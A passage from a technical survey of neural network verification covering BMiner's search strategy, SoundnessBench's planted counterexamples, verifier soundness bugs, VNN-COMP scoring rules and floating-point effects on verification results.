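In 2026, Ren and colleagues instead used the steady rise of the bounds to skip levels when searching for the point where a branch's bound first becomes positive. One version of their verifier, BMiner, checks subproblems at depths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on below its starting point until it finds a positive bound, then locates the exact level by binary search. If the bound first becomes positive 20 levels down, this takes 11 bound computations instead of 21.

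The other version extrapolates from how fast the bound rises with depth. If the bound is −4 at the root and −3 at depth 5, it has risen by 0.2 per level, so BMiner next tries depth 20, where the bound would reach 0 at that rate. Both versions queue the branches they pass on the way down, which keeps the search complete.

Skipping levels can save at most about half of the bound computations, because every leaf of a proof still needs its own positive bound and about half of the subproblems in the tree are leaves. BMiner also has to choose several neurons at once, without seeing how each split changes the bounds. On average, the extrapolating version took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, and the other version took about 4% less.

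The same experiments offer a newer comparison of Oliva with α,β-CROWN, on 100 problems for each of the five networks:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMiner, doubling steps | 366 | 8 | 374 |
| BMiner, extrapolating | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva found six times as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but 80 fewer proofs, so it solved fewer problems overall. This reverses the 2025 result, in which both versions of Oliva solved far more problems than α,β-CROWN. The ranking evidently depends on which problems the researchers choose and how they configure the programs. Oliva's lead in counterexamples is more consistent, appearing on all five networks. But the verifiers differ in more than their search order, and an initial gradient attack might have found many of the same counterexamples.

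BMiner's count may be low partly because the algorithm, as published, reports a violation only when it has fixed every neuron and the bound is still negative. ABONN and Oliva check whether the relaxation optimum of each subproblem they visit is a real counterexample. Adding this check to BMiner would require one run of the network per subproblem and would let it look for counterexamples at the deep levels it already reaches.

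In the same month, July 2026, Davis and colleagues published a lookahead rule for choosing which neuron to split. It solved up to 57% more problems in their tests and produces additional constraints that speed up later proofs. The rule doesn't determine which subproblem to visit next, so a verifier could combine it with Oliva's order.

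## 2024 to 2026: planted counterexamples and what complete search also misses

When attacks and verifiers both fail on an image, as they did on almost all of BaB-Attack's 3,200 hard instances, nobody knows whether a counterexample exists. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removed this doubt by training networks to have counterexamples at points chosen in advance. A search that finds nothing at one of these points has missed a counterexample, and any proof a verifier reports there is wrong.

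### Training a network around a hidden violation

The networks classify random points instead of images. Each point has 10, 25 or 75 coordinates between −1 and 1, and one of two labels assigned at random. For each network, the researchers drew 20 points and put a non-overlapping box around each, with ε = 0.2 or 0.5. In each of ten boxes they planted a counterexample close to a corner, with every coordinate at least 98% of the way from the centre to the edge. They planted nothing in the other ten, so that developers could not assume that every box contained a counterexample.

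Training has two conflicting goals, since the network must misclassify the planted point but classify the rest of the box correctly. For the first goal, let m be the margin at the planted point against the planted wrong label. The loss is

max(0, m + 0.01).

Training lowers m until the wrong label leads by 0.01, where the loss reaches zero. The lead can still grow larger, but this loss no longer pushes it. The usual cross-entropy loss would keep increasing the lead, and the researchers found that a large lead made the counterexample easier to attack. (As printed, their formula seems to take the two scores at different inputs, but their definition of a counterexample requires both at the planted point.)

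Adversarial training serves the second goal. In each round, PGD searches the box for new adversarial examples, with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and the network learns to classify them correctly. Training on only the newest examples made convergence difficult, because correcting one often brought back errors at older ones. The researchers therefore kept the 300 most recent perturbations for each box and trained on all of them, for 5,000 rounds.

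Both measures were necessary. In tests on four small convolutional networks, keeping 1 or 10 perturbations produced no hidden counterexamples. Keeping 300 produced averages of 5.8 to 10 out of 10 across the networks, but at most 1.2 without the margin loss.

After training, the researchers attacked the boxes again with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They kept only the cases in which neither attack found a counterexample, which left 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks.

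On two networks, they also used PGD to estimate how far each planted point lies from the nearest correctly classified input. The average distance was 0.00026 on a network with average pooling and ε = 0.5, and 0.00073 on a small vision transformer with ε = 0.2. A cube extending 0.00026 in every direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the first network's 25-dimensional box. Random sampling would have practically no chance of finding a region that small, although the actual violating region may extend much further in some directions.

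### How many the verifiers found

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per case. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two versions each, one that fixes neurons on or off and one that splits the input box into smaller ones. They also tested PyRAT, which propagates sets of possible values through the network, and two yearly releases of Marabou.

Most versions found no planted counterexamples on most architectures. When splitting neurons, α,β-CROWN found an average of 17.5% of them on the average-pooling networks, 12.5% on the fully connected networks with five hidden layers, 5.5% on those with four, 2.5% on the deepest convolutional networks, and none on the other five architectures.

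These averages give every network the same weight, even if only a few of its planted counterexamples survived. The 12.5% comes from finding one counterexample out of 13, and the 17.5% from finding seven out of 20, all seven on the same network. In total, this version found 10 of the 206, or about 5%.

In the next table, "plain" ReLU networks are the convolutional and fully connected ones without pooling. The first and last columns are counts calculated from the published percentages.

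| Verifier | Found on plain ReLU networks, of 137 | Average found, average pooling | Average found, sigmoid | False proofs, of 206 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 3 | 17.5% | 0% | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 3 | 0% | 65% | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 3 | 7.5% | 0% | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 10% | 55% | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 | 0 | 25% | 55% | 29 |
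| Marabou, 2024 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 0 |

No version of activation-pattern search found more than 4 of the 137 counterexamples on plain ReLU networks, where it should work best. No verifier found any on the tanh networks or the vision transformers, although PyRAT and the 2024 Marabou could not run the transformers.

When the researchers ran α,β-CROWN on one average-pooling network with five random seeds, the share of planted counterexamples it found varied between 56% and 67%. They attribute this variation to the random starting points of the verifier's own PGD attack. That attack, rather than the tree search, therefore found a few of the "hidden" counterexamples that earlier gradient attacks had missed.

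The time limit was also short for a complete search, and the tests did not include BaB-Attack, Oliva or the linear-region attack. Testing these three methods on the same networks would be more informative than testing them on undecided images, because a counterexample is known to exist whenever a method fails to find one.

### False proofs from a shared library

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all occurred on two average-pooling networks. Average pooling replaces each patch of values with its mean. The kernel size is the width of the patch, and the stride is how far the patch moves from one mean to the next. Both verifiers compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which computed them as if the stride always equalled the kernel size. When the two differed, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning, and the verifiers discarded subproblems that contained violations.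 The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug.

Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed this error, because they shared the faulty code. Marabou's 29 false proofs, on one tanh network and both transformers, had a different source. Its developers suspect its connection to part of Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou had reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample to contradict them, and the organisers discovered only later that the proofs were unsound.

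SoundnessBench can also miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to throw away a random share of new subproblems without checking them. On four networks, no false proof appeared until that share reached 38% to 45%. If every split creates two subproblems and the verifier throws away half, an average of one remains, so the search tends to run out of subproblems even if no bound is ever positive. The benchmark therefore seems to detect this bug only when the verifier drops almost enough subproblems to "prove" anything, and a verifier that drops a tenth of them could still pass.

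### Existence without frequency

The planted cases prove that a network can have a violation that five million PGD steps, AutoAttack and a run of a leading verifier all fail to find, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces such violations.

Hidden counterexamples are probably less common in other networks than in these, which had thousands of neurons and only 20 random points to learn, so they could easily fit an exception into a corner of a box. Ordinary adversarial training, which keeps only the newest perturbation, left no hidden counterexamples even when the researchers tried to plant them. But they tested this on only four small networks, and larger networks trained on real images could still develop hidden counterexamples by accident.

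The 5% detection rate also can't reliably estimate the number of real violations. If α,β-CROWN found ten counterexamples among undecided images, dividing by 5% would give an estimate of about 200. That calculation assumes that natural violations are as hard to find as planted ones, which the researchers designed to be hard to find.

### Hard cases that are safe

A case can also resist both attack and proof because it is safe and the verifier's relaxation is too loose. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks whose safety follows from their structure. One of their designs resembles the cancelling pairs of neurons that misled the relaxation in the earlier examples. It uses differences of the form

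ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c.

This difference is never negative, because ReLU never decreases as its input rises. If the correct label's score is a positive constant plus an average of such differences, and every other score is zero, no input can change the label.

For example, let b = 0.1, c = 0 and s range from −1 to 1. At s = −0.1, the triangle relaxation allows the first neuron to output 0 and the second to output 0.45. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of −0.45 for the difference, whose true minimum is 0. If the constant is 0.2, the true margin is at least 0.2, but the relaxed margin is −0.25.

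Suppose the score averages 100 such pairs, each with its own input s. Splitting a neuron raises the lower bound for its pair from −0.45 to 0.1 at most. A verifier that uses only this relaxation has to split at least 46 pairs on every branch before the bound becomes positive, which creates more than 10¹³ subproblems. It would run out of time, although a person can prove the result in one line. A relaxation that considered the two neurons of each pair together could prove it without splitting.

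Another design by Troxell and colleagues uses a mixed-integer program to compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, then sets ε just below it. The answer is only as reliable as the solver's arithmetic, which matters most when ε is very close to the distance. The other designs for ReLU networks avoid this problem because their proofs use algebra. Using these designs, the researchers found several numerical tolerance problems and one programming error in popular verifiers.

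### What the 2025 competition adds

The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs many verifiers on the same cases. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the organisers check a claimed violation by running the submitted input through the network themselves in ONNX Runtime, ignoring the output that the tool reported. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reported a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

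The best tools found nearly the same number of violations on most benchmarks. Outside SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 1,032 violations in the main track, NeuralSAT found 1,025 and PyRAT found 1,018. α,β-CROWN had or tied for the highest count on every benchmark. It led NeuralSAT by four cases on CIFAR-100 images, one on Tiny ImageNet and two on sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN left 71 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases undecided, so the tools may have missed violations there.

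The differences were much larger on a new version of SoundnessBench with 50 planted violations. α,β-CROWN found all 50, while NeuralSAT found 30 and returned 12 false proofs. CORA, a verifier from Munich, found none and returned 18 false proofs. The perfect score shows that a verifier can find planted violations when its developers know the kind of case to expect. It does not mean that α,β-CROWN can find hidden counterexamples in general, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, the description stated that every case was violated, and each team chose its tool's settings.

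SAT ReLU, another benchmark with known answers, turns 100 logical formulas into networks, much like the 3-SAT construction described earlier. Half of the formulas can be satisfied, and each of these gives a violation. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100. PyRAT and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, were better at finding violations than at proving that none existed. PyRAT found all 50 violations but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs, and nnenum found 35 violations and completed 9 proofs.

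Two other benchmarks give limited evidence of how many counterexamples remain after gradient attacks fail. For the vision transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps to remove most cases with adversarial examples. Three verifiers then found no violations among the 200 remaining cases, and α,β-CROWN proved 125 of them safe. For a benchmark on power grids, the proposers chose cases that a simple PGD attack could not break. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 5 of these 69 cases. PyRAT found them in 3, as did SobolBox, which is itself an attack that samples inputs and then improves them locally.

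SobolBox also shows the danger of treating a failed search as a proof. The sentence-classifier benchmark has 1,080 cases, and α,β-CROWN found violations in 647. SobolBox found only 215 of these and reported that the property held in 403 of the other 432.

### When rounding decides whether there is a violation

Only 21 of those 403 answers counted as wrong under the competition's strictest rule. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation when they reran the counterexample and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. Allowing the tolerance raised the number of wrong answers across the main track (including missing counterexamples) from 62 to 495, because more counterexamples then counted against claimed proofs. On SoundnessBench, the 30 false proofs earned points under the exact rule and penalties under the tolerant one, even though the correct answers were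 known.

The tolerance also changed the ranking on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. NNV, a verifier that can use statistical guarantees instead of proofs, reported that the property held in 190 of 200 cases. It came first under the exact rule but last under the tolerant one, where 19 of its results counted as wrong.

A difference this small can be a single rounding step. In single precision, numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart. If two labels both score near 10, a rounding error in either score can turn a tiny negative margin into zero or a positive number. Rounding can also put an input just outside the allowed box, since attacks often leave many coordinates exactly on its edge. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and not on another.

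*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains that the organisers changed the rule again. The input must now lie exactly inside the allowed region, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime computes the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any competing proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample doesn't refute any proof. For example, if the smallest true margin in a box is 0.00005, the property holds, but an input at that minimum would pass a check with a tolerance of 0.0001. Under the new rule, that input can't be used to penalise a correct proof.

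The new rule makes the result reproducible on the competition's computers, but it can't establish how a borderline input behaves on other computers, because the reference program also rounds.

Solvers also tolerate small errors in variables that should be integers. In the mixed-integer program (MIP), a neuron's output a must satisfy a ≤ u·s, where the switch s should be 0 when the neuron is off. But a solver may accept s = 0.00001 as zero. With u = 10, a neuron that should output 0 can then output 0.0001, and later layers can magnify the difference. A MIP solution therefore only approximates a real run of the network. Rerunning the network exposes a false counterexample, but no single run can reveal that a similar error made the solver discard a subproblem.

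The order of additions can also change the result. In single precision, adding 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, because that format cannot represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds it down. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1, and so does double precision in either order. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, depending on hardware, software and how many inputs they process at once.

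Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such sums into an MNIST classifier as hidden triggers. On a graphics processor, one of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all ten missed both a trigger based on precision and the hardest of three triggers based on the order of additions. Verifiers normally prove statements about the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program computes something slightly different.

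Like SoundnessBench, these networks show what can happen but not how often it does. In an ordinary network, changing the order of additions usually affects only the last digits of the scores. That is enough to create or remove a violation when the margin is almost zero. Exact searches often return inputs with such margins, because a solver asked for any input with a margin of zero or less may return one at exactly zero.

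A counterexample found by a verifier therefore needs to be rerun on the deployed network, with the same precision, hardware, software and batch size as in deployment. If the deployed program's output varies from run to run, the counterexample needs several runs. For images, the rerun should also include conversion to ordinary 8-bit pixels, because a violation that is real for the network could disappear when someone saves the image. On a scale from −1 to 1, rounding to the nearest of 256 levels can move a pixel by up to 0.0039, which is 15 times the average distance from a planted counterexample to the decision boundary on the average-pooling network.
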